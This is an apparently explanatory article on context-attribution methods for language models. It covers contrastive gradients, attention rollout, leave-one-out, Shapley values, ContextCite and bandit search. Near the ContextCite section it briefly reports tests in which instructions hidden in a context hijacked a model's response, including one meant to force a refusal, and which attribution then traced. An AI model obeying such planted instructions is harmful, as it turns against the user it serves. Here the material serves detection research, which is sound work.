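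Relative context saliency works differently. It uses gradients, which describe how strongly a quantity would respond to a small change in the numerical representation of an input token. The quantity here is the difference between the generated token's probabilities with and without context, $d = P_{\text{ctx}}(y_i) - P_{\text{no-ctx}}(y_i)$. The metric is the share of the total response that belongs to context tokens:

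$$\nabla_{\text{ctx}} = \frac{\sum_{c \in C} \lVert \nabla_c\, d \rVert}{\sum_{t \in \text{input}} \lVert \nabla_t\, d \rVert}$$

If the responses of the context tokens add up to 3 and those of all input tokens to 5, the saliency is 0.6. This measures how much of the model's sensitivity lies in the context, but does not establish that the context changed the prediction. A long context may get a large share just by containing many tokens. Sarti and colleagues found that saliency was poor at identifying which tokens are context-sensitive.

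| Metric | Score for *elles* | Range | What it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 0.80 | 0 to 1, with 0.5 for no change | Probability of the generated token |
| P-CXMI | 1.39 | Any number, with 0 for no change | Probability of the generated token |
| KL divergence | 0.87 | 0 upwards, no limit | Whole distribution |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.21 | 0 to 0.69 | Whole distribution |
| Relative context saliency | Needs gradients | 0 to 1 | Gradients for every input token |

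### Choosing a threshold

Using any of these numbers to identify context-sensitive tokens requires a decision rule. In their main evaluation, Sarti and colleagues flagged every token that scored more than one standard deviation above the mean for its sentence, a rule they call naive.

Suppose the seven tokens of "Sont-elles à l'hôtel ?" have these KL scores, and that in this version the model would have started with "Sont" even without context.

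| Token | Sont | - | elles | à | l' | hôtel | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL score | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The mean is 0.14 and the standard deviation 0.30, so the threshold is about 0.44. Only *elles* exceeds it.

The rule is convenient because it needs no tuning, but its threshold depends on the scores in each sentence. If *elles* had scored 0.01, because the model would have written it anyway, the threshold would have dropped to about 0.035 and *hôtel*, with a score of 0.05, would have exceeded it. The rule therefore tends to select something in every sentence, whether or not anything depends on context. When Sarti and colleagues applied PECoRe to unlabelled Wikipedia text, they raised the threshold to two standard deviations to see only the most striking cases. In the hotel example with the lower score for *elles*, that would narrowly exclude *hôtel*.

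The method can also select too few tokens. Because of a general property of means and standard deviations, no more than half of the tokens in a sentence can lie above the first threshold, and no more than a fifth above the second. At two standard deviations, no token can be selected in a sentence of five tokens or fewer. These limits matter little in translation, where context usually determines only a few words, but they could matter a lot in RAG, where most of a short answer may come straight from a retrieved passage.

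One very high score can also make the rule miss another high score. Suppose a seven-token sentence contains one token with a KL score of 5.07, another with 0.87, and five with scores close to zero. The highest score raises the threshold to about 2.6, so the rule misses the token with 0.87, which it found easily when no other token scored high. A bounded metric such as Jensen–Shannon divergence should reduce this problem.

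A fixed threshold avoids all three problems. Qi and colleagues, whose MIRAGE system applies the same search with KL divergence to RAG answers, tried both approaches. They calibrated the threshold by choosing the value that agreed best with human judgements on 142 annotated examples. It did somewhat better than the sentence-by-sentence rule when they compared the resulting citations with annotators' labels. But calibration requires annotated examples. The annotators marked which documents supported an answer without knowing which ones the model had used, so calibration tunes a contributive method towards corroborative labels. A threshold that suits one model or type of question may also not suit another.

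Researchers who only want to know what kinds of words depend on context don't need a threshold. *When Does Translation Require Context?* identified its types of problem by averaging P-CXMI by part of speech and by vocabulary item, and then reading through the highest-scoring words. This approach can't label every token in a new translation.

### Context-dependent words with low scores

The model used the context to generate the prefix that forced decoding holds fixed, so some of the context's contribution remains in that prefix after the context is removed.

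Sarti and colleagues found a clear example in a translation about trade with Central America. An earlier sentence had translated "goods" as the masculine *biens*, and the model used *biens* again in the next sentence. Without context, it would have used the feminine *marchandises*, and "taxed" would have been *taxées* instead of *taxés*. PECoRe flagged *biens* but not *taxés*, because French grammar requires *taxés* once *biens* is in the prefix, and the model can predict it with or without the earlier sentence.

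They regard this as correct, since *taxés* doesn't depend directly on anything in the context. This is a reasonable definition of context sensitivity, and it usefully points to the word where the context made a difference. But the model would have written *taxées* without the context. Someone who wants to know everything the context changed should also compare the output with a translation the model produces freely without context, even though the prefixes will then differ.

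The problem probably gets worse as outputs get longer. If the first sentence of an answer repeats a date from a retrieved passage and the third calculates someone's age from it, removing the passage may have little effect on the age because the date is still in the answer. MIRAGE has the same problem, since Qi and colleagues also keep the original prefix when they remove the context.

A word can also score low because the model would have produced it anyway. P-CXMI can't exceed the negative logarithm of a token's probability without context. In the hotel example, *elles* has a probability of 0.20 without context, so its score can go as high as 1.61. *Ils* has a probability of 0.75, so its score can't go above 0.29, even if the context makes the model completely certain. The method is therefore much more likely to flag the pronoun in a question about a pair of sisters than in one about a pair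 of brothers, even when the cues are equally clear.

The search is therefore best at finding tokens for which the context overrode the model's default, and weak at finding those for which the context only confirmed it, as in the pandas question. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this, because a small rise in the probability of *ils* looks the same as the small fluctuations that any extra text can cause.

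### Starting from human translations

In *Which Tokens Need Context?*, Appicharla, Gain and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which words in human translations need context, without using a translation model. They used TED talks translated between German and English, in both directions, and English conversations translated into Hindi.

Their main measure is fertility, the number of words in the translation that alignment software links to a given source word. They aligned each source sentence with its translation, then put another source sentence in front of the source sentence and ran the software again. If an English "it" loses its link to the German *sie* while a noun in the preceding sentence gains one, they interpret this as *sie* depending on the context instead of the sentence. They also used entropy to measure how much fertility varied within each part of speech. Context increased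 this variation more for function words, such as pronouns and auxiliary verbs, than for content words.

When Appicharla and colleagues added context, average fertility hardly changed, but its distribution did. Prepending the previous sentence reduced the fertility of pronouns by 13.4% from German to English, 12.3% from English to German and 11.5% from English to Hindi. The fertility of proper nouns fell by at most 2%. This fits the assumption about pronouns behind the test suites, and they present the results as a ground truth for judging translation models.

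The control condition makes that hard to accept. When Appicharla and colleagues used a random sentence from anywhere in the collection as context, pronoun fertility still fell by 8.5% and 7.4% for the two German directions, and by the full 11.5% for Hindi. A random sentence can't help anyone translate a pronoun. They explain that the alignment software may link similar words even in unrelated sentences, and a word like "it" is likely to appear in any sentence. If so, well over half of the effect for German, and all of it for Hindi, comes from the software. The human translations also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment could not show what a translator would have written without the context.

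The approach also works with categories of words, while PECoRe works with individual tokens in a particular output. Proper nouns as a group may barely need context, yet the model that translated "CEP" got the council's name right only because it had the previous sentence. A model may also fail to use context for a pronoun that plainly requires it. Data from human translations can show where a model should use context, but finding where it did use context requires comparing that model's own predictions.

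## Tracing a token to its context with gradients and attention

Once PECoRe has flagged a token such as *elles*, its second step looks for the context words that led the model to write it. The model first continues from the same prefix, "Sont-", without the context, and writes *ils* instead. Sarti and colleagues then choose a number, called the attribution target, that expresses the difference the context made. A feature attribution method scores every input token by its influence on that number. They keep only the context tokens' scores and select the highest with a threshold rule like the one in the first step. The result is a list of pairs, such as *elles* and "sisters".

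Given only a sentence from a Wikipedia passage about multiple sclerosis, a model translated "MS" as *SEP*, the French abbreviation. Given the preceding sentence as well, it used *la maladie* ("the illness"), which is correct but vaguer. PECoRe traced this choice to "MS" in the earlier English sentence, but not to *sclérose en plaques*, the full name in the earlier French sentence. Sarti and colleagues suggest that this may be why the model used a generic term. In a Turkish translation, a model translated "rotation" as *rotasyon* instead of *döngü* ("loop"), and PECoRe traced this to *rotasyonları*, a form of the same word in the previous sentence.

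### Contrastive gradients

PECoRe's main attribution method, like relative context saliency, uses gradients. It takes the gradient of the target with respect to each input token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token) and scores the token by the gradient's norm, or length.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, developed the contrastive version of this method. Given "Can you stop the dog from", the language model GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary gradient methods usually give the most credit to the last word, "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing". That doesn't explain why the model preferred "barking" to "crying". The contrastive score therefore compares the chosen word $y_t$ with an alternative $y_f$, called the foil:

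$$S(x_j) = \lVert \nabla_{x_j}\,( q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x) ) \rVert$$

Here $q$ is the model's output for a word and $x_j$ is the embedding of input token $j$. "From" raises the output for both words about equally, so most of its influence cancels out. "Dog" then stands out when the foil is "crying", and "stop" stands out when the foil is "walking".

Yin and Neubig tested whether such explanations help people by asking ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. The explanations raised the students' accuracy only slightly, from 61.4% without one to 64.0% with an ordinary gradient explanation and 65.6% with a contrastive one.

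The students saw a variant that multiplies the gradient by the embedding, which can give positive or negative scores. Yin and Neubig left the gradient norm out of the study partly because it is never negative and so doesn't show the direction of an influence. PECoRe has the same limitation. If the text before the hotel question also mentioned some brothers, "brothers" could score as high as "sisters" even though it made *elles* less likely.

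### What the contrast adds

Sarti and colleagues tested two attribution targets. One is the probability of the generated token with context minus its probability without context. For a context token $c$, the gradient of this difference is

$$\nabla_c\,[P_{\text{ctx}}(\textit{elles}) - P_{\text{no-ctx}}(\textit{elles})] = \nabla_c\,P_{\text{ctx}}(\textit{elles}) - 0$$

The second term is zero because the input without context doesn't contain $c$, so changing $c$ can't affect the result. Subtracting it therefore gives the same scores as an ordinary gradient. Using the no-context probability of *ils* instead would make no difference. In the appendix that defines suitable attribution methods, Sarti and colleagues require only that the scores depend on the target, and they don't address this problem.

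The ordinary gradient of a probability still involves some contrast, because probabilities have to add up to 1. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, then

$$\nabla p_t = p_t \sum_v p_v\,(\nabla z_t - \nabla z_v)$$

This compares the chosen token $t$ with every alternative, weighting each alternative by its probability. In the hotel example, *ils* has 0.15 of the 0.20 probability not assigned to *elles*, so it accounts for three quarters of the comparison. But if the context had reduced the probability of *ils* to 0.001, *ils* would hardly count, even though it is the word the context ruled out.

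The other target is the KL divergence between the two distributions. Its gradient does depend on the run without context:

$$\nabla_c D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{v} \log\frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(v)}{P_{\text{no-ctx}}(v)}\;\nabla_c P_{\text{ctx}}(v)$$

The no-context probabilities are constants here, but they determine each token's weight. In the hotel example, the weights are 1.39 for *elles*, −1.61 for *ils* and zero for everything else. This is close to the contrast between *elles* and *ils* that Yin and Neubig would calculate, without anyone having to choose the foil.

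In MIRAGE, the version of PECoRe for retrieved passages, Qi and colleagues use the run without context only to find the alternative word. They then calculate the probability of *elles* minus that of *ils* in the run with context. Both terms depend on the context, so the difference is a real contrast.

This formula fails when the model would have chosen the same word without context. The target is then a probability minus itself, so every context token scores zero. The first step can flag such a word, for instance when the context raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.95. PECoRe's targets still produce scores in that case.

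MIRAGE runs two forward passes, one with context and one without, and then one backward pass per flagged token to compute the gradients. If the first step flags 12 tokens in a 200-token answer, only those 12 require a backward pass. Qi and colleagues still expect the computation required to increase significantly with larger models and longer contexts.

### Strong cues with small gradients

A gradient measures the effect of a small change, which may be very different from the effect of removing a word. Suppose that a model can write only *elles* or *ils*, and that the probability of *elles* depends on a cue of strength $a$ and a neutral word of strength $b$:

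$$p(\textit{elles}) = \sigma(2a + 0.1b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The target is $p(\textit{elles}) - p(\textit{ils})$. Its gradient is $4p(1-p)$ for the cue and $0.2p(1-p)$ for the neutral word, where $p$ is the probability of *elles*.

| Strengths | p(elles) | Gradient of the cue | Gradient of the neutral word | p(elles) without the cue |
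|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| a = 5, b = 1 | 0.99996 | 0.0002 | 0.000008 | 0.52 |

In the second row, the cue raises the probability of *elles* from about one half to nearly one, yet its gradient is close to zero. This is called saturation, and it happens because the probability is already so high that making the cue slightly stronger or weaker barely changes it.

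Saturation doesn't change the ranking in this example, because both gradients shrink by the same factor. The cue still scores 20 times as high as the neutral word, so a rule that selects unusually high scores would include it. Saturation becomes a problem when someone adds up scores over several generated tokens, because the tokens the model was most confident about contribute almost nothing.

The ranking itself can be wrong if the cue's contribution alone saturates inside the network. For example, suppose the formula contained $2\tanh(a)$, which levels off as $a$ grows, instead of $2a$. At $a = 5$ and $b = 1$, the neutral word's gradient would be about 275 times the cue's, even though removing the cue would lower the probability of *elles* from 0.89 to 0.52.

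Integrated gradients address this by starting from a baseline input that carries no information and moving towards the real input in small steps. The method averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the distance that each input has moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

Here $x'$ is the baseline and $f$ is the target. In the original example with $a = 5$, starting from $a = b = 0$ gives the cue a score of 0.99 and the neutral word 0.01. The scores add up to the total change in the target, from 0 to almost exactly 1. The early steps cover the range where the cue still changes the prediction.

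Each step requires its own backward pass. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) used 20 steps, which would turn the 12 backward passes in the MIRAGE example into 240. The scores also depend on the baseline, which in that paper is the embedding of the token that marks the end of a text. The points between that embedding and a real word's embedding don't correspond to any word, so the model may respond to them differently than it does to real text.

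### Attention weights as scores

Attention weights seem to offer a simpler way to trace a token to its context. The models discussed here are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, attention updates every token's representation with information from other tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ depends on how well token $i$'s query matches token $j$'s key, and token $i$ receives the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel.

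The attention weights for each token add up to 1, and the forward pass already computes them. Sarti and colleagues tried two ways of using them as scores. One averages the weights over all heads and layers. The other uses the single head that agrees best with human annotations, so it requires annotations to find that head.

An attention weight doesn't show how much information a token passes on. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 2 contributes a vector of length 0.4. Attention is also only one part of a layer. A residual connection carries each token's previous representation forward unchanged, and a feed-forward network, which contains most of the layer's parameters, then transforms the result. Finally, the weights are the same whether one wants to explain *elles* or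 *ils*, so they can't explain a choice between the two.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) cites studies in which attention concentrated on uninformative tokens, and others in which removing or altering attention weights left a model's performance unchanged or improved it. In the paper's tests on BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, raw attention was worse than random scores at highlighting the word that determined the answer.

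### Following information through the layers

Attention weights also miss indirect influence. Suppose a two-layer model is predicting *elles*. In the first layer, "they" attends to "sisters" with a weight of 0.6. In the second layer, the position that predicts *elles* attends to "they" with a weight of 0.8 and to "sisters" with a weight of 0. Information from "sisters" may have reached that position through "they", but the second-layer weights don't show this.

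Attention rollout, which *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced, follows such routes. It averages the attention matrix over the heads of each layer, mixes it equally with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the results across all $L$ layers:

$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

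In the example, the route through "they" gives "sisters" a score of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Rollout takes little compute, in proportion to the number of layers times the square of the number of tokens. But it assumes that half of each new representation comes from other tokens, and *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) found that the share is considerably lower. Rollout also ignores the value vectors and the choice of output token. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to generative models and reported a mean average precision of 23.1 on the question-answering dataset SQuAD, against 73.7 for the paper's own method. Rollout was designed for models that classify text, so this is a demanding test.

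Value zeroing, proposed in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, sets a token's value vector to zero in one layer so that the token passes no information to the others. It then recomputes the layer and uses cosine distance to measure how far the other tokens' representations move. The queries and keys stay the same, so the attention weights don't change, as they would if the token were deleted from the input. Unlike raw attention, the score accounts for the value vectors, the residual connection and the feed-forward network.

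Translation requires separate scores for the encoder, the decoder and the connection between them, which *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) computed for speech models. Computing all the value-zeroing scores for 1,000 tokens means recomputing every layer 1,000 times, which takes about as much compute as 1,000 forward passes. Another method, usually rollout, then combines the layers' scores into one score per token. In BERT, the combined scores matched the effect of blanking out words better than any other method in the comparison, but the rank correlation was only 0.26, or 0.31 after fine-tuning on the task.

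*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) introduced ALTI-Logit, which splits the logit of the chosen token into contributions from the input tokens. The output of attention is a sum over tokens, so each attention layer's change to the logit can be split into one part per token. ALTI-Logit traces these parts back to the input by multiplying contribution matrices across layers. These matrices reflect the attention weights, as rollout's do, but also the vectors that tokens pass on.

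Because ALTI-Logit explains a particular logit, it can also explain the difference between the logits of *elles* and *ils*, which neither rollout nor value zeroing can do. It requires a specially written forward pass but no gradients. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) had to adapt this pass for the Llama models. ALTI-Logit treats the attention weights as constants to make the calculation manageable, so it attributes nothing to a word whose only effect is to make the model attend to "sisters".

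Qi and colleagues suggest all three methods as lighter options for MIRAGE because they need only forward passes. This argument is more convincing for rollout and ALTI-Logit than for value zeroing, at least with long contexts. Rollout and value zeroing would also lose the contrast between the chosen word and its alternative. Qi and colleagues leave the comparison to future work, but warn that the choice of method could significantly affect how faithful the citations are.

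### Influence through earlier generated tokens

Because PECoRe and MIRAGE keep the generated prefix fixed, they miss influence that passes through it, as when *taxés* agreed with *biens*.

The gap matters more when a model reasons in steps. One question in MorehopQA, a dataset of multi-step problems, is how many letters there are between the first and last letters of a film director's first name. According to the context, the director is Martha Coolidge, so the answer is four. If a model first writes "Martha" and then counts the letters, the count depends on the model's own earlier output.

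Walker and Ewetz developed CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations) to trace this kind of influence. For each generated token, or each generated sentence to save time, CAGE uses an existing attribution method to score everything before it, including the model's earlier output. It replaces negative scores with zero and scales the rest to add up to 1. The scores become the links of an attribution graph, in which influence runs only from earlier to later text.

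Suppose the model's final sentence gets 60% of its influence from the earlier sentence that names Martha, 30% from the question and 10% from the film passage. The earlier sentence gets 90% from the passage and 10% from the question. Looking only at direct influence, the question seems three times as important as the passage. CAGE adds the indirect routes, which gives the passage 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and the question 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36. For longer chains, it uses

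$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

where $A$ holds the direct links and each higher power adds routes with one more step. The sum is finite because influence can't run backwards.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." as distractors into arithmetic problems, which the models then solved. The attribution had to explain the final sentence of the answer. An original sentence counted as covered if its share of the credit was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. The table shows the proportion of original sentences covered, averaged across the four models.

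| Underlying attribution method | Direct influence only | With CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Replacing sentences, measured by KL divergence | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Replacing text with a language model's predictions | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Replacing sentences, measured by log-probability | 0.23 | 0.43 |

Walker and Ewetz report an average improvement of 40% on this test and a maximum of 134%. Most of the average improvement comes from the last two methods, which had the lowest scores without CAGE. The gains for the two gradient-based methods are under 10%. The measure also gives higher scores when credit is spread evenly, which isn't necessarily how a model uses the sentences of a problem.

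Their abstract presents the 40% as a gain in faithfulness, but their faithfulness tests show smaller gains. In these tests, they replaced prompt sentences in order of score and measured how quickly the original output became less probable. CAGE did better than direct influence in all 120 comparisons, by an average of 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on MorehopQA and a task of listing facts from the prompt. Some differences were negligible, such as 0.184 against 0.185 (lower is better), but the consistency suggests that indirect influence is worth including.

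The calculation assumes that influence passes along a chain in fixed proportions, regardless of content. Suppose a model writes a sentence that takes a woman's birthplace from one passage and her birth date from another, and then uses the date to work out her age. When CAGE scores whole sentences, it attributes the age to both passages, although the birthplace wasn't used to work it out. Scoring individual tokens should reduce this problem, but it requires more computation.

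Setting negative scores to zero also hides any passage that made the output less likely. Walker and Ewetz defend this choice because negative scores can cancel out or flip sign as they pass through the graph. In their tests on 100 MorehopQA examples with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, relaxing either constraint on the scores made CAGE less faithful with sentence replacement, but removing the scaling slightly improved the results with attention × integrated gradients. They nevertheless say that relaxing either constraint consistently reduced faithfulness.

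The scaling also makes it hard to tell whether an answer depended on context at all. Every generated token gets exactly one unit of credit spread over the prompt, even if the model produced it almost entirely from parametric memory. CAGE can rank the parts of a prompt by their influence, but finding out whether the retrieved passages made any difference still requires a comparison with a run without them.

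## Tracing an output to its context by removing passages

The most direct way to find out whether a passage affected an answer is to remove it from the prompt and see whether the answer changes. This requires only the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of its answer, not gradients or attention weights.

### Leave-one-out and repeated facts

Leave-one-out removes one passage at a time. The model first answers with the full context. Forced decoding then scores the same answer without passage $c_i$, and the passage's score is the fall in log-probability:

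$$\mathrm{LOO}(c_i) = \log P(y \mid x, C) - \log P(y \mid x, C \setminus c_i)$$

Here $y$ is the whole answer. If removing a passage lowers the answer's probability from 0.80 to 0.20, the passage scores log 4, or 1.39. A context of 50 passages takes 51 runs of the model, one with the full context and 50 that each leave out one passage.

The scores become misleading when passages repeat each other, as search results on the same topic often do. Suppose passages A and B both state the answer to a question, and the model gives that answer these probabilities:

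| Passages in the prompt | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| A only | 0.90 |
| B only | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.92 |

Together, A and B raise the probability from 0.10 to 0.92, but removing either one alone lowers it only to 0.90. Each passage therefore scores 0.02 in plain probabilities, and someone who saw only these scores would wrongly think that neither passage mattered.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides a group's total gain among its members. For a passage, it is the average increase in probability from adding that passage to the prompt, taken over every order in which the passages can be added. A comes first in half the orders and raises the probability by 0.80. In the other half it comes second and raises it by 0.02, so its Shapley value is 0.41. B's value is also 0.41, and the two add up to 0.82, the context's total contribution.

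The leave-one-out score of 0.02 is how much the answer's probability would fall if that one passage were removed, which is useful to someone deciding whether to delete it. The Shapley value of 0.41 is the passage's share of the whole context's effect. Neither score alone shows that the passages duplicate each other. If A and B supplied separate clues, and either one alone raised the probability to 0.51, their Shapley values would still be 0.41, but their leave-one-out scores would also be 0.41. A large gap between the two scores is therefore a sign of repetition.

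For $N$ passages, the Shapley value of passage $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{N-1}{k}^{-1}\sum_{\substack{S \not\ni i \\ |S| = k}}\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the answer's probability, or its log-probability, when the prompt contains only the passages in $S$. An exact calculation needs every possible subset. That takes four runs for two passages but over a million for 20, so in practice researchers estimate the values or replace them with something cheaper.

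Deleting text can also change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Removing the second sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie. The removal score for that sentence would therefore reflect both the missing fact about Charlie and the new false claim that John sometimes visits San Francisco.

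### ContextCite

ContextCite removes many sentences at once, at random, and estimates from the results how much each one contributed. It works as follows:

1. Split the context into $d$ sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw $n$ random masks. Each mask $v_i$ is a list of ones and zeros that keeps each source with probability one half.
3. For each mask, score the original response by forced decoding, which gives a probability $p_i$.
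4. Convert each probability to a logit, $\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, but logits can take any value, which suits a linear model better.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from the mask, and use its weights as the attribution scores.

The fitting method is LASSO, which adds a penalty for large weights to the usual squared error:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\;\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} - b - w \cdot v_i\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|$$

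The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, so 32 masks can be enough for a context of 98 sentences, as in one example about the weather in Antarctica. With so few masks, an ordinary linear fit would have more unknowns than observations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement usually depended on only a few sentences. When it does, the number of masks required grows with the number of influential sentences and only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

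Using 32 masks requires 32 forward passes, which take about 32 times as much compute as generating the response, though they can run in parallel. The same passes can be used to attribute every statement in the response. Attributing a single sentence uses the probability of that sentence given the response so far.

A linear model assumes that each source adds the same amount whatever else is present, which is false when sources repeat the same fact. Fitting it to all four rows of the table above, without the penalty, gives A and B a weight of 2.32 each, which correctly identifies both as influential. But the fitted model predicts that removing one of them would lower the probability from 0.97 to 0.76, while the actual probability falls from 0.92 to 0.90.

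This gets worse as more sentences state the same fact. If five sentences state it and any one of them is enough, a given sentence matters only when the mask removes the other four, which happens one time in 16, so its weight is about a sixteenth of the full effect. Its Shapley value would be a fifth. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that their method fails in such cases, and they recommend holding a few masks out of the fit to test its predictions.

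### Two tests based on removal

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures to evaluate attribution scores. The top-$k$ log-probability drop is the fall in the response's log-probability after removing the $k$ highest-scoring sources together:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log P(y \mid x, C) - \log P(y \mid x, C \setminus \text{top } k)$$

A larger drop means the method found more influential sources. For $k = 1$, leave-one-out gets the best possible result by definition, but for larger $k$ it may not. Suppose the example has a third passage that affects only the wording of the answer, and removing it lowers the probability by 0.04. Leave-one-out ranks this passage first, so its top two are the third passage and either A or B. Removing those two leaves one copy of the fact. A method that ranked A and B highest would get a far larger top-2 drop.

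The linear datamodeling score (LDS) evaluates all the source scores together. One draws new random masks and, for each mask, adds up the scores of the sources it keeps. LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these sums and the response's actual probabilities under those masks. It is 1 if the sums and the probabilities rank the masks in the same order, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Because LDS depends only on order, it can't show whether scores are the right size. In the two-passage example, scores of 0.02 each and scores of 0.41 each both get a perfect LDS of 1. Trinh and colleagues point out that both measures work by removing passages, so they favour attribution methods that do the same and can miss distortions that arise when the model has already learned a fact in training.

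Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples each from TyDi QA (questions about a Wikipedia article), HotpotQA (questions that combine several documents) and CNN DailyMail (news summaries). With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradient norms, averaged attention weights and semantic similarity on both tests. Averaged attention came close on Llama but did badly on Phi-3-mini. ContextCite's LDS was lower when the sources were single words, perhaps because words depend on one another more than sentences do.

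The scores also helped improve answers. When Llama 3 8B answered again using only the sentences that had most influenced its first answer, its accuracy rose on HotpotQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that when the first answer was wrong, the model had often found the right sentences but misread them among the irrelevant text.

In another test, they hid instructions in the context to hijack the model's response. ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama 3 8B. On Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 that an algorithm had optimised. In the main text, they claim more than 95% for both types of attack, which these small samples don't support.

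One of ContextCite's apparent failures may have been a correct attribution. An attack was supposed to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise an article about a town in New York, but ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire, rather than to the attack. The model refused to discuss that sentence even without the attack.

### Getting by with fewer runs

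Several later methods aim to make attribution by removal more efficient. Trinh and colleagues describe AttriBoT as a direct approximation of leave-one-out that saves computation, and TracLLM as a method for long contexts that combines leave-one-out-style scores with an informed search.

A search can save many runs by removing large blocks of text first, then testing smaller pieces only within the blocks that affect the output. If one of 64 passages is influential, removing each half in turn and repeating this within the influential half finds the passage in 12 runs instead of 64. But if two copies of a fact fall in different halves, removing either half has little effect, so the search can't tell where to look next.

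Trinh and colleagues compared the methods by their effect on the accuracy of Llama 3 8B's answers. Keeping only TracLLM's top-ranked segment preserved 50% of the accuracy that the context had added, and removing that segment lost 75% of it. The corresponding figures were 38% and 38% for ContextCite, and 25% and 38% for AttriBoT. ContextCite did best when the comparison used the top three segments, so these results don't establish a general ranking.

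*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses earlier results to choose each set of passages. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best slot machines while spending as little as possible on the bad ones. The method starts with a rough probability distribution over each passage's weight. In each round, it draws a random weight from each distribution, builds a prompt from the passages whose drawn weights are positive, and measures the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens. It then uses this measurement to update the distributions. Passages that seem unhelpful soon drop out of most prompts, so the remaining runs focus on the promising ones.

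The table shows the log-probability drops for Llama 3.1 8B when each method had 40 runs. SHAP is a widely used way of estimating Shapley values.

| Dataset | Passages removed | Bandit method | SHAP | ContextCite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 0.521 | 0.475 | 0.429 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 0.717 | 0.648 | 0.632 |
| TyDi QA | 1 | 0.596 | 0.596 | 0.429 |
| TyDi QA | 5 | 0.893 | 0.872 | 0.631 |
| CNN DailyMail | 1 | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.358 |
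| CNN DailyMail | 5 | 1.129 | 1.041 | 1.025 |

Pan and colleagues claim that their bandit method needs up to 30% fewer runs. On a second measure, based on text similarity, the method did better with 40 runs than SHAP did with 60 on both question-answering datasets, but not on news summaries. They acknowledge that it can settle on a poor solution and that SHAP or ContextCite may do better when many runs are available.

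ContextCite's low scores here are surprising because Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that their fit identified more influential sentences than SHAP's, especially with few runs. Part of the difference may arise because Pan and colleagues used ContextCite's official code, which fits logits, while the other two methods fitted log-probabilities. The table therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing passages adaptively.

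They also argue that their method captures interactions between passages, because it keeps a matrix recording which passages appeared together. But the matrix doesn't include the resulting probabilities, so it can reflect an interaction only indirectly, through the effect of earlier results on which passages the method tried next.

### Replacing the runs with a prediction

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calculates exact Shapley values for single tokens, but for a simpler predictor than the language model. It stores each context token with a numerical representation of the text just before it. To explain a token in the answer, it finds the stored entries whose preceding text most resembles the answer so far. Each of these neighbours counts as a vote for its own token, and closer neighbours get more weight. In the Shapley calculation, a set of context tokens has value 1 if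 its votes for the answer's token at least equal the votes against, and 0 otherwise. This simple rule allows the values to be computed in time proportional to the square of the number of tokens, without trying every subset.

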